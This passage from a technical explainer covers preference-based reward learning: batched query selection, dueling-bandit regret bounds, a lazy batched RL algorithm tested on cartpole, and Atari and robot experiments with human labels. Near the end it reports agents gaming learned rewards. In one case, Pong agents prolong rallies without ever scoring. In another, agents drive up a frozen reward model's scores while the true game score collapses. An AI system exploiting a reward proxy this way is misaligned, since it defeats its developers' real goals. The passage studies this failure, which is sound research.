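In *Asking Easy Questions*, simulated robots learned faster with this rule, and people found the questions easier. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) also reports fewer wrong answers than with volume removal, especially among the early queries. A better selection rule can thus improve the labels without changing the batch size. It can also be used to decide when to stop. Bıyık and colleagues assign a cost to each question and end the session when no remaining question is worth its cost.

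The change weakens the theory. Bıyık notes in his 2022 thesis that always picking the query with the most mutual information can, in unusual cases, do much worse than the best sequence of queries. The 2024 paper doesn't restate the theorem about batches.

It does add a fifth batch method, based on determinantal point processes (DPPs), probability models that favour varied sets. For two queries with scores p and q, the method rates the pair as

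(p × q)² × (1 − s²)

where s is their similarity, from nearly 0 for distant queries to 1 for identical ones. In the six-query example, suppose s is 0.98 for D and E and 0.06 for A and E. The ratings are then 0.0024 and 0.048, so the method prefers A and E by a factor of 20. For larger batches it uses a determinant, which extends this calculation to any number of queries, and adds one query at a time.

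Biyik and colleagues tested all the methods with 100 randomly generated sets of true weights per task. The simulated person made no errors and answered 60 queries, or 90 on Lunar Lander. The DPP method was the best batch method on four of the five tasks, and successive elimination was best on Lunar Lander. Boundary medoids, medoids and greedy selection again followed in that order. A general-purpose search for the best batch did worse overall than successive elimination when given as much time as the slowest of the other methods.

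Much of the DPP method's advantage may come from variety alone. In an earlier version, *Batch Active Learning Using Determinantal Point Processes* (2019), Bıyık, Anari and colleagues tuned how much weight to give the queries' individual scores. On Driver the best weight was zero, so once the computer had preselected 200 informative queries, using their scores again didn't help.

The new timings are shorter but show the same pattern. Generating queries one at a time took from 36 seconds per query on Driver to 146 on Swimmer, while every batch method took about three to four seconds. The one-at-a-time method couldn't finish in reasonable time on Fetch, a robot-arm task added in 2024, where the search has to set 266 action values for each pair. Biyik and colleagues also compared progress over the first four minutes, which is long enough to prepare six queries one at a time on Driver and only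 one on Swimmer, compared with 60 to 80 in batches.

### Between one and ten

Both papers suggest starting with small batches and enlarging them later, because early queries are more informative than later ones. Small batches at the start would let the computer use the first answers almost at once, and larger batches would save time later, when each new answer changes the weights less. The researchers left this for future work.

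Another option is to keep asking one question at a time but search fewer pairs. In a 2022 experiment, Bıyık chose each query from 200 ready-made driving trajectories, which form 19,900 pairs instead of 500,000. On a version of Driver with ten features, the learned weights reached an alignment of 0.77 with the true weights (1 is perfect) after 20 comparisons, against 0.64 with random queries. Robot researchers still use one query at a time. For example, *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) selects each query by mutual information and updates its estimate of the weights after every answer.

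All these methods can manage without a trained agent, largely because they don't have to learn their features. Biyik and colleagues generated their trajectories from random actions and could still learn the true reward. People can show how they weigh speed against distance from the landing pad without seeing a successful landing, as long as the queries cover a wide enough range of both. Random trajectories may not be enough for a neural reward model that has to learn its own features, so new rounds of queries may also require training the agent.

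## Dueling bandits: how few rounds are enough

A dueling bandit is a problem in which a learner looks for the best of K options by comparing two at a time. Each comparison gives one noisy answer, like a label from a person who sometimes makes mistakes. Researchers have worked out how much a learner loses when it can use only a few rounds of comparisons. Their algorithms start with small batches and then use larger ones, as Bıyık and Sadigh suggested for robots.

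### Regret

Dueling bandits can be used in web search. An operator with several formulas for ranking results can mix two rankings on one page and infer from the clicks which one users prefer. Each test may show real users a poor ranking, and regret adds up how much worse the rankings shown are than the best available one.

An option's gap is the probability that the best option beats it, minus one half. The regret of one comparison is the average gap of the two options in it. Suppose the options are four rankings, and W, the best, beats X 55% of the time, Y 65% and Z 90%. The gaps of X, Y and Z are 0.05, 0.15 and 0.40. Comparing Y with Z gives a regret of 0.275, comparing W with X gives 0.025, and comparing W with itself gives zero. Over a million comparisons, choosing pairs at random would give a total regret of about 150,000.

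*Batched Dueling Bandits* (Agarwal, Ghuge and Nagarajan, 2022) introduced the version with limited rounds. The algorithm must fix all the comparisons in a round before receiving any of that round's answers. It is given in advance the total number of comparisons, T, and a number B that limits the rounds. (B is not the batch size, b.) If B equals T, the algorithm can adapt after every label.

### Compare, drop the losers, enlarge the batch

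The simplest of their algorithms compares every pair of remaining options equally often. In round r it makes c = T^(r/B) comparisons of each pair, so each round's count is T^(1/B) times the previous one. It then drops any option that lost to another by a clear enough margin. The winner's share of the comparisons must exceed one half by more than

√(ln(6TK²B) / 2c)

where ln is the natural logarithm. This margin is wide enough that the algorithm keeps the best option with a probability of at least 1 − 1/T. With T = 1,000,000 and B = 6, the number of comparisons per pair grows tenfold each round. If every observed win rate equals the true one, the four rankings fare as follows.

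| Round | Comparisons of each pair | Labels in the round | Win rate needed to drop an option | Dropped | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 60 | over 100% | none | 9 |
| 2 | 100 | 600 | 82% | Z | 90 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 60% | Y | 200 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 53% | X | 250 |

The algorithm finds W after 13,660 labels, with a total regret of 549. For the remaining 986,340 comparisons, it compares W with itself, which adds no regret.

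Small gaps require large batches, because the number of comparisons needed to detect a gap grows with one over the gap squared. Z is so poor that 100 comparisons with each rival are enough to detect its gap, while X needs thousands. But each comparison with X adds little regret because its gap is small, so the total regret from an option grows only with one over its gap.

With fewer rounds, the batches must grow faster, so the algorithm makes more comparisons than it needs to eliminate an option. An option that narrowly survives one round stays in for all of the next, which is T^(1/B) times larger. With B = 2, the algorithm compares each pair 1,000 times and drops Y and Z, but X survives. Only one round is left, so the algorithm uses the remaining 994,000 comparisons on W against X. The total regret is 25,750, 47 times as much as with B = 6.

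### How regret depends on the number of rounds

With 100 options there are 4,950 pairs to compare. To avoid comparing them all, Agarwal and colleagues designed an algorithm that first picks a random seed set of about √K of the K options, here ten. In each stage it compares the seed options with each other (45 pairs), chooses one that no other seed option has clearly beaten, and compares this candidate with all 99 other options. If some option clearly beats the candidate, the algorithm keeps only the options that did better than the candidate and compares all pairs among them.

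This shortcut relies on two assumptions. Strong stochastic transitivity means that the options have a true order and that the better option's chance of winning never falls as the two options get further apart in that order. If W beats X 60% of the time and X beats Y 70%, then W must beat Y at least 70% of the time. The stochastic triangle inequality limits W's margin above 50% to the sum of the other two margins, 10 and 20 points, so W can beat Y at most 80% of the time. The Bradley–Terry model satisfies both assumptions and gives W a 78% chance of beating Y.

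Under these assumptions, the expected regret is at most of the order of

K × B × T^(1/B) × log T / smallest gap

and the algorithm uses at most 2B + 1 rounds, because most stages need two. "Of the order of" means that the formula leaves out a constant multiplier. For T = 1,000,000, the parts that depend on B are as follows.

| B | Rounds, at most | T^(1/B) | B × T^(1/B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
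| 3 | 7 | 100 | 300 |
| 6 | 13 | 10 | 60 |
| 14 | 29 | 2.7 | 38 |
| 20 | 41 | 2.0 | 40 |

The length example followed the same root law, with 1,024 lengths in place of T comparisons. The product B × T^(1/B) is smallest when B is close to the natural logarithm of T, which is 13.8 for a million comparisons and only about 21 for a billion. Raising B beyond that doesn't improve the bound.

At this point the bound is K × (log T)² / smallest gap. The best algorithms that adapt after every label have a bound of K × log T / smallest gap, so using up to a million rounds instead of 29 improves the guarantee by only one factor of log T. That factor disappears in an ordinary bandit, where the learner tries one option at a time and receives a numerical reward. Esfandiari, Karbasi and colleagues (2020) proved in *Regret Bounds for Batched Bandits* that going from a constant times log T rounds to T rounds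 reduces the regret by at most a constant factor.

Agarwal and colleagues also proved that any algorithm with at most B rounds has regret at least on the order of K × T^(1/B) / (B² × smallest gap) on some set of preferences. The total number of comparisons has to grow from almost nothing to T in B rounds, so in some round it must grow by a factor of at least T^(1/B). The proof uses a gap that is too small to detect before that round but large enough for the comparisons in that round to add a lot of regret.

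There is a gap between the two bounds. With 13 rounds, the upper bound contains a factor of 10, while the lower bound contains a factor of 2.9 and is also divided by 13². The bounds show that using very few rounds leads to high regret, but not whether a given project needs eight rounds or 25.

Agarwal and colleagues simulated 100,000 comparisons on four datasets with between six and 100 options, using B = 16, which allows at most 33 rounds. The algorithm had about as much regret as RMED1, the best of the methods they tested that adapt after every label. Regret was higher with B = 8 and higher still with B = 2.

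### When only the winner is clear

Real preferences may not have a consistent order. People might prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, but prefer W to all three. W is then a Condorcet winner, an option that beats every other option more than half the time. A random seed set is risky here, because an option's results against the seed options do little to predict its results against the rest.

The algorithm that compares all pairs still works, but its regret bound multiplies log T by K². *An Asymptotically Optimal Batched Algorithm for the Dueling Bandit Problem* (Agarwal, Ghuge and Nagarajan, 2022) later reduced the K² factor to K. In each round, its algorithm picks as the candidate the option that has clearly beaten the most others. It compares those beaten options only with the candidate, and compares every other option with all remaining options. The best option is therefore compared with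 all remaining options until it becomes the candidate. From then on, a round with 100 options needs at most 99 pairs instead of 4,950.

With about log T rounds, the regret bound still has a separate term that contains K² but doesn't grow with T. For 100 options and a smallest gap of 0.1, that term is about 18 million even without its constant factor, which is more than the regret a million comparisons could cause. The theoretical improvement therefore matters only for extremely long runs.

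In practice the algorithm does much better than this bound. Agarwal and colleagues tested it on six real datasets, including election ballots and sushi preferences. With 16 to 19 rounds, it roughly matched one well-known fully adaptive method on five of them, and with six more rounds it roughly matched RMED, the strongest method, on the same five.

### Why some results need only log log T rounds

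Gao, Han and colleagues (2019) showed in *Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem* that ordinary bandits need even fewer rounds when the standard is minimax regret. The bounds above depend on the gap, so an algorithm must do especially well when the best option is easy to recognise. Minimax regret considers only the gaps that are worst for the algorithm. The best achievable minimax regret is of the order of √(KT), and about log log T rounds are enough to reach it.

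For T = 1,000,000, the part of the bound that depends on T is 10,000 with two rounds, about 2,700 with three, 1,600 with four and 1,250 with five. With unlimited rounds it is 1,000, so five rounds come within 25% of that.

Gao and colleagues' two plans differ in the size of the early batches. With three rounds, the first two batches end after about 100 and 10,000 trials in the plan for gap-dependent regret, and after about 2,700 and 139,000 in the minimax plan. If one option is obviously bad, the minimax plan wastes many more trials on it. This is acceptable under the minimax standard because the waste is still small compared with the regret in the hardest cases.

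Five rounds are therefore enough only for this weaker guarantee. For gap-dependent regret, Gao and colleagues proved that an algorithm needs at least about log T / log log T rounds.

### Regret and the number of labels

Regret is a sensible measure when the people comparing outputs are users of a product. But a developer who buys labels pays the same for a comparison of two bad outputs as for any other. In the four-ranking example, the 986,340 comparisons of W with itself have no regret, but at $1.30 each they would cost about $1.3 million, and the developer would learn nothing from them.

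Extra rounds look less valuable if we count only the labels needed to find W. A developer who knew that the smallest gap was 0.05 could use the same margin rule and compare every pair about 3,700 times in one round. This would take about 22,000 labels, against 13,660 in four rounds. The single round has six times as much regret (about 3,300 against 549) but needs only 1.6 times as many labels. A second round can even increase the number of labels. With B = 3, the algorithm takes 30,600 labels in two rounds because its second batch is larger than it needs to be.

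Wang and Ding (2026), in *Tree-Guided Identify-Then-Exploit*, treat finding the winner and minimizing regret as separate goals. Under the Condorcet condition, their method finds the winner using a number of labels proportional to the number of options and, apart from a logarithmic factor, to one over the gap squared. If all the gaps shrink tenfold, the usual regret bound grows about tenfold, but the number of labels needed grows about a hundredfold.

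Training a reward model also takes more than finding the best option. Deb, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Replicable Dueling Bandits*, point out that a learner with low regret must make most of its comparisons among options almost as good as the best, where the answers are close to coin flips. It collects few labels on poor outputs, but a reward model has to give those outputs low scores, or an agent may learn to produce them. *Active Human Feedback Collection via Neural Contextual Dueling Bandits* (2025) gives a more useful guarantee, a bound on how far the learned policy can fall short of the best one for a given number of labels. Halving that bound takes about four times as many labels.

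### Fixed options and changing agents

The bandit results also assume that the same K options remain available and that their win rates never change. According to *Practical and Optimal Algorithm for Linear Contextual Bandits with Rare Parameter Updates* (2026), log log T updates can still suffice in ordinary bandits when the options change at every step, if the options are drawn from a fixed distribution and their rewards depend linearly on known features.

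In the online method that *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* describes, every update to the agent changes the answers that people compare. Learning from a changing source can take many more rounds. For ordinary bandits whose rewards may change arbitrarily, Esfandiari and colleagues proved that an algorithm needs at least about √(T/K) rounds to match the best possible regret over T trials with K options. With four options and a million trials, that is 500 rounds, leaving out the constant. An agent's behaviour usually changes less than this worst case allows, so neither 500 nor the figure of 14 for an unchanging source is a forecast for reward learning.

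The theory applies most directly when the outputs already exist, for example when a developer wants to know which of ten finished language models people prefer. Each round then requires little more than waiting for answers, so 29 rounds may be practical. If each round also required one of the agent runs priced earlier, 29 rounds would cost $5,800 for the model with 8 billion parameters and $278,400 for the one with 70 billion. *A Tutorial* (2025) summarizes related theory for agents that act over many steps, in which about log T changes of policy can be enough under certain conditions, though with more training on each batch of data.

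## Training a new agent for every label: the cartpole study of 2025

Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, analysed two algorithms for comparing the behaviours of an agent in training rather than a fixed set of options. The first trains a new agent for every label. The second, a "lazy" version, collects unlabelled pairs of behaviours and asks people to label them in batches. With ten features and 10,000 pairs, about 100 batches are enough for nearly the same guarantee, but the lazy version still trains an agent for every pair.

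### From a label to a new agent

As in Bıyık and Sadigh's robot tasks, the reward is a weighted sum of d known features, and labels follow the Bradley–Terry formula. Each trajectory's features are summed over time, with later moments counting less.

Each round of the basic algorithm has five steps:

1. Fit the weights to all the labels so far.
2. Draw a random set of weights from a normal distribution (a bell curve) centred on the fitted ones.
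3. Train an agent on the reward that these random weights define.
4. Let this agent and the previous round's agent produce one trajectory each.
5. Ask a person which trajectory is better.

The spread of the random weights depends on what the labels have covered. The algorithm keeps track of this in an information matrix,

V = λI + Σ x xᵀ

where x lists the differences between two trajectories' features, x xᵀ is the table of products of those differences, I is the identity matrix and λ is a positive starting amount. Suppose there are two features, λ is 1, and nine labelled pairs differed by 1 in the first feature and not at all in the second. The diagonal entries of V are then 10 and 1, and the first weight varies only 1/√10, or 32%, as much as the second from one draw to the next. Successive agents therefore tend to differ in how they treat the second feature, which is the one people haven't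 yet been asked about.

The usual alternative to random weights is to search for the agent that could turn out best under any plausible weights. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues explain that this search is intractable even in small problems, whereas training on one sampled reward is ordinary reinforcement learning. They prove that each sample has at least an 8.6% chance of being optimistic, meaning it rates the best possible improvement on the previous agent at least as highly as the true reward does. That chance is high enough for their guarantees to hold.

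Wu and Sun (2023), in *Making RL with Preference-based Feedback Efficient via Randomization*, also compare each agent with its predecessor. They point out that as an agent's behaviour becomes more predictable, two of its own trajectories become too similar to be worth comparing.

### What the guarantees cover

Regret here is the reward by which the two compared agents fall short of the best possible agent, averaged over the two and added up over T rounds. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, it is at most of the order of

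√(κ × d³ × T × log(dT/δ)³)

Each round has one label and one agent, so T is the number of labels and also the number of agents. The symbol κ measures how uninformative a label can be when one trajectory is far better than the other. It is the largest value of 2 + exp(g) + exp(−g) over all possible score gaps g, which is about 57 if gaps can reach 4 and about 22,000 if they can reach 10.

Ignoring the logarithmic factor, the average regret per round falls tenfold when the number of rounds grows a hundredfold. Doubling the number of features multiplies the bound by 2.8. The same doubling would multiply Wu and Sun's earlier bound, which covers a narrower class of problems, by eight.

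Low total regret doesn't ensure that the last agent is a good one. For that purpose, a variant of the algorithm draws its random weights around zero instead of around the fitted weights. Its agents explore whatever the labels haven't settled and may behave badly throughout. At the end, the algorithm averages the fitted weights from all rounds and trains one more agent on the average. That agent's shortfall is at most of the order of

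√(κ × d³ × log(dT/δ)³ / T)

so halving it takes about four times as many labels and four times as many training runs.

These formulas show how the requirements grow, but they are poor forecasts. For ten features, κ = 57 and a shortfall of 0.1, the second formula gives about 5.7 million rounds even without the logarithm. The formulas also leave out the computation needed for each training run, which has to bring the agent within 1/√T of the best possible reward for its sampled weights. Each run must therefore be more accurate as the number of rounds grows.

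Schlaginhaufen and colleagues list three practical problems with the basic algorithm. Training an agent in every round causes long delays, a person has to be available in every round, and people label many uninformative pairs. The lazy version deals with the last two problems.

### Waiting until the information has doubled

The lazy version can measure the information in a pair before anyone labels it, because V depends on the trajectories' features and not on people's answers. It uses the determinant of V, which is the product of the diagonal entries when all other entries are zero. A larger determinant means that the labels confine the weights to a smaller region.

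The algorithm does not change the fitted weights while it collects pairs. Once the determinant has grown by more than a factor of 1 + C since the last update, the algorithm stops and requests labels. The developer chooses the constant C. In this invented example, C and λ are both 1, and the determinant starts at 1.

| Pair | Difference in feature 1 | Difference in feature 2 | Determinant after adding the pair |
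|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 1.36 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0 | 1.52 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0 | 1.56 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.3 | 1.70 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.6 | 2.26 |

The determinant passes 2 with the fifth pair, so the batch is complete.

Pairs 1 and 5 carry most of the information, and the algorithm doesn't need a label on every pair. It uses D-optimal design, a statistical method for choosing the measurements that make the determinant as large as possible, which researchers have also applied to language reward models. For each pair, the design sets the number of times n to ask about it so as to maximize

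log det(V + Σ n × x xᵀ)

with no more queries in total than there are pairs in the batch. Finding the exact optimum is hard, so the algorithm works greedily. It repeatedly adds the query that raises the determinant most, and it stops early if the determinant reaches the value that the whole batch would have given.

In the example, the greedy algorithm chooses pair 1 (determinant 1.36), pair 5 (1.85) and then pair 1 again (2.34). The final determinant is above 2.26, so three labels replace five. If the algorithm doesn't stop early, the greedy choice still achieves at least 63% of the best possible value of the logarithm. The calculation treats the second answer on pair 1 as new evidence, but a person who sees the same pair twice will probably repeat their answer, so a developer should ask someone else the second time.

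People can answer all the queries in a batch at the same time. The algorithm then refits the weights and trains an agent on them, and this agent serves as the comparison for every pair in the next batch. Agarwal and colleagues published batched algorithms for dueling bandits in 2022, although Schlaginhaufen and colleagues believe that theirs is the first method to allow parallel answers, even for dueling bandits.

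### About 100 updates instead of 10,000

The lazy version makes at most

d / log(1 + C) × log(1 + T(LH)² / (λd))

updates. L is the largest size that the features can have at one moment. H is the effective length of a trajectory, which is 100 if each moment counts 99% as much as the one before.

The number of updates is bounded because the determinant can grow only so much. It starts at λ^d, and each update requires it to grow by a factor of more than 1 + C. After T comparisons it can be at most (λ + T(LH)²/d)^d. With d = 10, C = 1, T = 10,000 and (LH)²/λ = 1, it can grow by a factor of at most 1,001^10, which is about 99.7 doublings. Each update requires it to more than double, so there can be only about 100 updates.

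Waiting longer increases regret because the algorithm keeps sampling from outdated weights. The regret bound grows by a factor of √(1 + C).

| C | Updates, at most | Regret bound multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 725 | 1.05 |
| 1 | 100 | 1.41 |
| 3 | 50 | 2.00 |
| 9 | 30 | 3.16 |

With C = 1, a million pairs would need at most 166 updates. The bound also depends little on the size of the features. Raising (LH)²/λ from 1 to 10,000 increases the bound for 10,000 pairs from 100 to 233 updates.

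A lemma in the study's appendix gives a limit of about 60 updates for the main example, but its proof assumes that the greedy design's final determinant is always at least 1.58 times that of the full batch. The algorithm stops as soon as its determinant matches the full batch's, and in the five-pair example the final determinant was only 3% larger, so the figure of 100 is safer.

The batches differ greatly in size. If the pairs are spread evenly over the ten features, the determinant doubles each time the number of pairs grows by roughly 7%. The batches then grow from one or two pairs at the start to about 670 at the end, much as they do in the batched bandit algorithms.

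### The agents still to be trained

Within a batch, the lazy version draws new random weights for every pair and trains a new agent on them. It also trains a comparison agent after each update, so it trains slightly more agents than the basic algorithm.

| For 10,000 pairs | Basic algorithm | Lazy version |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | 10,000 | 10,000 at most |
| Times that people are asked | 10,000 | about 100 |
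| Reward fits | 10,000 | about 100 |
| Agents trained | 10,000 | about 10,100 |

Making fewer requests for labels mainly saves time spent waiting for people. If each request took two days, as with the crowdworkers described earlier, 100 requests would take 200 days and 10,000 would take 55 years. Fitting the reward less often saves little, because fitting ten weights takes very little computation. If each agent cost $200, the earlier estimate for a language model with 8 billion parameters, 10,100 agents would cost about $2 million, compared with $13,000 for 10,000 ordinary human labels.

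The agents within a batch don't depend on each other's results, so a developer with enough computers could train them simultaneously. This would shorten the wait without reducing the computation. The developer could also start each agent from an earlier one, as Asghari and colleagues do, instead of from scratch. The guarantee holds wherever training starts, as long as each agent comes close to the best possible reward for its own random weights.

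Schlaginhaufen and colleagues leave open whether fewer training runs would be enough. The random sampling is probably one obstacle. If a single agent supplied all 670 pairs in a late batch, one unlucky draw of weights would spoil the whole batch, and the proof guarantees only an 8.6% chance that a draw is optimistic.

They also mention reward-free learning as a possible solution. An agent would explore its environment once, thoroughly enough to work out a good policy for any later reward without new experience. This is efficient in theory, but developers normally use methods that improve a policy for one reward and need new experience each time the reward changes.

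### Balancing a pole on a cart

Schlaginhaufen and colleagues tested the algorithms on cartpole, a standard task in which a cart moves left and right to keep a pole upright. They used a version from Isaac Lab, a robot simulator made by Nvidia. The simulator's built-in reward formula supplied the labels, and no people took part.

The researchers ran each method ten times, with 30 iterations per run. In each iteration, they trained the agent for 30 steps of PPO (proximal policy optimization, a common reinforcement learning algorithm), then took five trajectories from the new agent and five from the comparison agent. Even the basic algorithm therefore collected five labels per agent rather than one, and at most 150 per run.

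The basic algorithm and the lazy version, with or without D-optimal design, all performed about as well as an agent trained by PPO on the true reward. The lazy version with D-optimal design performed best and needed far fewer labels than the other two. The three ranked the same by labels needed when they used the variant that explores around zero. That variant's agents did badly during training, as the theory predicts, but its final agents were also competitive.

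The agent trained on the true reward used 4,915,200 automatically computed reward values, about 33,000 times the preference method's maximum of 150 labelled comparisons. But it apparently needed only 50 PPO steps, while the 30 agents in a preference run took 900 in total, 18 times as many.

Training was very fast in this experiment. All 30 iterations took about 2 minutes and 50 seconds on one computer with a single graphics card, or less than six seconds each. A person who needed 20 seconds for each comparison would have taken 50 minutes to supply 150 labels. Measured in waiting time, the round cost F was about 0.3 labels, so training fewer agents would have saved almost no time. The experiment doesn't show how the method would perform when training takes much longer.

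The cartpole study is also a weak test of the bound on updates. With the settings of the earlier example, the bound allows 20 updates in 30 iterations, which is only a small reduction. The researchers used a simple formula for the spread of the random weights instead of the one in the theorem, and they fixed the number of PPO steps without checking that each agent was close to the best possible. They acknowledge that the evidence is limited to simple control tasks with synthetic labels.

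### How many labels are unavoidable

D-optimal design saved labels on cartpole, but no algorithm with regret of the order of √T can save labels on every problem. Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues (2023) proved this for a one-step problem in *Contextual Bandits and Imitation Learning via Preference-Based Active Queries*. In each of T rounds, the learner faces a new situation, picks two of A options and decides whether to ask a person which is better. Any algorithm that keeps its regret to the order of √(AT) on every such problem must make on the order of T queries on at least one of them.

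In the proof, the best option beats the others by only √(A/T), which is 0.02 with four options (A) and 10,000 steps (T). Finding that option takes on the order of A/0.02² labels, or 10,000. A learner that stopped asking much earlier could settle on the wrong option and lose 0.02 at every step, for a total loss of 200, which equals √(AT). The limit also applies to problems with trajectories, because one-step problems are a special case of them.

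Far fewer labels can be enough when the best option has a clear lead. Sekhari and colleagues' algorithm keeps all the preference functions that fit the answers so far and collects a human label only when those functions differ on which option is best. If the lead is 0.2 instead of 0.02, A divided by the lead squared falls from 10,000 to 100, although the algorithm's guarantee includes further factors.

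A developer can also accept more regret in exchange for fewer labels. Wu and Sun draw pairs of reward models at random from the plausible ones and ask a person to compare two trajectories only if the models' average disagreement about them exceeds T^(−β). If we ignore all factors except T, the regret is then on the order of T^(1−β) and the number of queries on the order of T^(2β). For T = 10,000, this gives the following figures.

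| β | Regret | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 3/8 | 316 | 1,000 |
| 1/4 | 1,000 | 100 |

Allowing ten times as much regret thus reduces the number of labels by a factor of 100. Another lower bound by Sekhari and colleagues shows that no algorithm can achieve a better tradeoff in T. But Wu and Sun's algorithm computes a new policy in every episode, whether or not it requests a label. With β = 1/4, it would compute 10,000 policies for about 100 labels.

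The lower bounds limit only the number of labels. They would allow an algorithm to collect 10,000 labels in a few batches and train one agent after each batch.

### A single training run

Some theoretical work suggests that agents could change less often. *A Tutorial* describes log T policy changes, but for agents that receive ordinary rewards, and it adds that current algorithms still change policy almost as often as they collect data. The method for human preferences in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, published in October 2026, still changes the policy after every label.

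An older method, from *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (Wang, Liu and Jin, 2023), needs only one training run. It places a program between an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm and the person giving answers. The program keeps a set of reward functions that fit the answers so far. When the algorithm needs a reward for a trajectory, the program returns the value these functions give if they roughly agree. If they don't, it pauses the training and has people compare the trajectory many times with one fixed trajectory, recorded from random behaviour at the start. It then converts the share of comparisons that the trajectory wins into a score and discards the reward functions that no longer fit.

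Wang and colleagues contrast this with asking a human about every trajectory, which would interrupt training at every iteration and require more human work the longer training runs. They also reject learning the whole reward before training begins. Without a good existing dataset, the developer would first have to find informative trajectories, which can be as hard as the reinforcement learning problem itself.

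With their method, the number of labels depends on how complicated the reward is and how accurate it has to be. It doesn't increase just because the agent needs more practice. For a reward that is a weighted sum of features, the number of pauses grows roughly in proportion to the number of features, ignoring logarithmic factors. People can answer the repeated comparisons in each pause in parallel.

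But the guarantee requires more labels. According to Schlaginhaufen and colleagues, the number of labels needed for a given shortfall grows with κ² in Wang and colleagues' bound and with κ in their own. If score gaps can reach 4, the extra κ is a factor of 57. The fixed comparison trajectory may be part of the reason. Once the agent has improved, it beats random behaviour almost every time, so it takes many comparisons to show how much better one good trajectory is than another.

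## Atari games and simulated robots: labelling while the agent trains

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues also trained only one agent per task, but training continued while people labelled the agent's behaviour, and the reward model kept adjusting to their answers. On Atari games, an agent received 5,500 labels during a run of about a day. The researchers estimated that the computation for one run cost about $25, so training a new agent from scratch for every label would have cost about $137,500 per game.

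### Three processes at once

The system consists of three processes that run at the same time:

1. The agent plays the game or moves the simulated robot and trains on the current reward model's scores.
2. A second process cuts pairs of clips, one to two seconds long, from the agent's behaviour and sends them to a person.
3. A third process fits the reward model to the answers collected so far and passes the new parameters back to the first.

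The person can choose a clip, call a tie or answer "can't tell". A tie counts as half a vote for each clip, and the system discards pairs marked "can't tell".

No process has to wait for another to finish, but the agent always trains on scores that don't yet reflect the latest answers. The delay is short while labellers are working. An Atari run had 50 million steps, or roughly 580 a second if it took a day, so the agent took about 2,300 steps during a four-second answer. Irregular working hours caused more trouble. Christiano and colleagues suspect that contractors' uneven pace concentrated the labels on a few kinds of situation, which may be one reason human labels did slightly worse than computed ones on most Atari games.

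The reward model never restarted from scratch. On Atari it looped over the most recent 3,000 labels, so that new labels kept enough influence as the total grew. It processed about one label for every ten steps of the agent, or five million in a full run, counting repeats. It therefore processed about 900 labels for each one collected, which was practical because the network was small.

### Which clips to show, and when

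Christiano and colleagues trained an ensemble of three reward models and averaged their scores. Each model learned from its own random sample of the labels, drawn with replacement, so the three disagreed where there was little evidence. To choose queries, the system sampled ten times as many pairs of clips as it needed and kept those for which the three predictions had the highest variance. In the earlier committee example, the variance is 0.029 for pair X and 0.007 for pair Y, so this rule also selects X.

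The labels came fastest at the start. On the robot tasks, a quarter of them (175 of 700) compared clips of an untrained agent. After that, the labelling rate was proportional to

2,000,000 / (T + 2,000,000)

where T is the number of frames so far, so it had halved after two million frames. On Atari, people labelled 500 pairs before training began. The formula then used five million instead of two million, which brings the rate down to a half after five million frames and to a tenth after 45 million. The schedule is a compromise between having a good reward model early and keeping some labels for behaviour that the agent hasn't learned yet.

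### What a few hours of labels achieved

The robot tasks included making simulated bodies with two or four legs run. With 700 human labels, agents did nearly as well on all eight tasks as agents trained on the true reward formula. Contractors took three to five seconds per query, so 700 labels took less than an hour. Christiano and colleagues also tried labels that a program computed from the true reward. Human labels were 50% to 100% as efficient as these, except on a four-legged robot called Ant, where they were better. The contractors had been told to prefer clips in which Ant stood upright, which turned out to be useful guidance. But each result with human labels comes from a single run, while the others are averages of five.

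Results on the seven Atari games were more mixed. Human labels often worked about as well as a set of computed labels 40% smaller. On Enduro, a driving game, training on human labels led to better play than training on the true score, because people rewarded any progress towards overtaking another car. On Q*bert, the agent never got past the first level.

The researchers also taught behaviours that had no reward formula. They trained a one-legged robot to do backflips using 900 labels, which they supplied themselves in under an hour.

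It is hard to tell from the Atari scores how many labels are enough. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) repeated six of the games with a different reinforcement learning algorithm and listed their scores beside the 2017 scores.

| Game | 2017, 3,300 labels | 2017, 5,500 labels | 2018, 3,400 labels | 2018, 6,800 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
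| BeamRider | 10,000 | 10,000 | 4,000 | 3,000 |
| Breakout | 20 | 20 | 40 | 100 |
| Enduro | 0 | 0 | 1,400 | 1,600 |
| Pong | 20 | 20 | 19 | 19 |
| Q*bert | 5,000 | 13,000 | 7,800 | 5,800 |
| Seaquest | 800 | 1,200 | 800 | 1,000 |

In 2017, the extra 2,200 labels raised the score on two games and made no difference on four. In 2018, doubling the labels raised three scores and lowered two. Some of these differences may be due to chance, since each setting had only about three runs. The choice of training algorithm mattered more on several games, especially Enduro.

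### When all the labels come first

Christiano and colleagues tested their method by removing one part at a time, using computed labels. In the most important of these tests, they collected all the labels at the beginning of training, and the agents did poorly. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same moves. The reward model had captured only part of the goal, and there were no later labels to correct it.

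This is direct evidence of distribution shift, though from an extreme case. The early clips came from an agent that had learned nothing, so they contained hardly any good play to compare. The test shows that one batch from an untrained agent isn't enough, but not how a second or third batch would have changed the result, or whether continuous labelling is better than ten rounds.

Ibarz and colleagues ran a test that is more relevant to retraining from scratch. They took reward models from successful runs, which had learned from labels on both poor and skilled play, stopped updating them and used them to train new agents. The new agents did not do significantly better on any game than agents trained alongside a changing reward model, and they did much worse on three, even though a finished reward model should make the task easier. On those three games, the agents found behaviour that the reward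 model scored highly and the game did not, and their predicted reward rose while their true score collapsed.

A new agent can find mistakes in the learned reward that the previous agent never encountered. A team that restarts its agent in every round should therefore keep collecting labels on the restarted agent, even if it already has thousands of labels. In the runs where labelling continued, Ibarz and colleagues saw scores drop temporarily but found no lasting exploitation of this kind.

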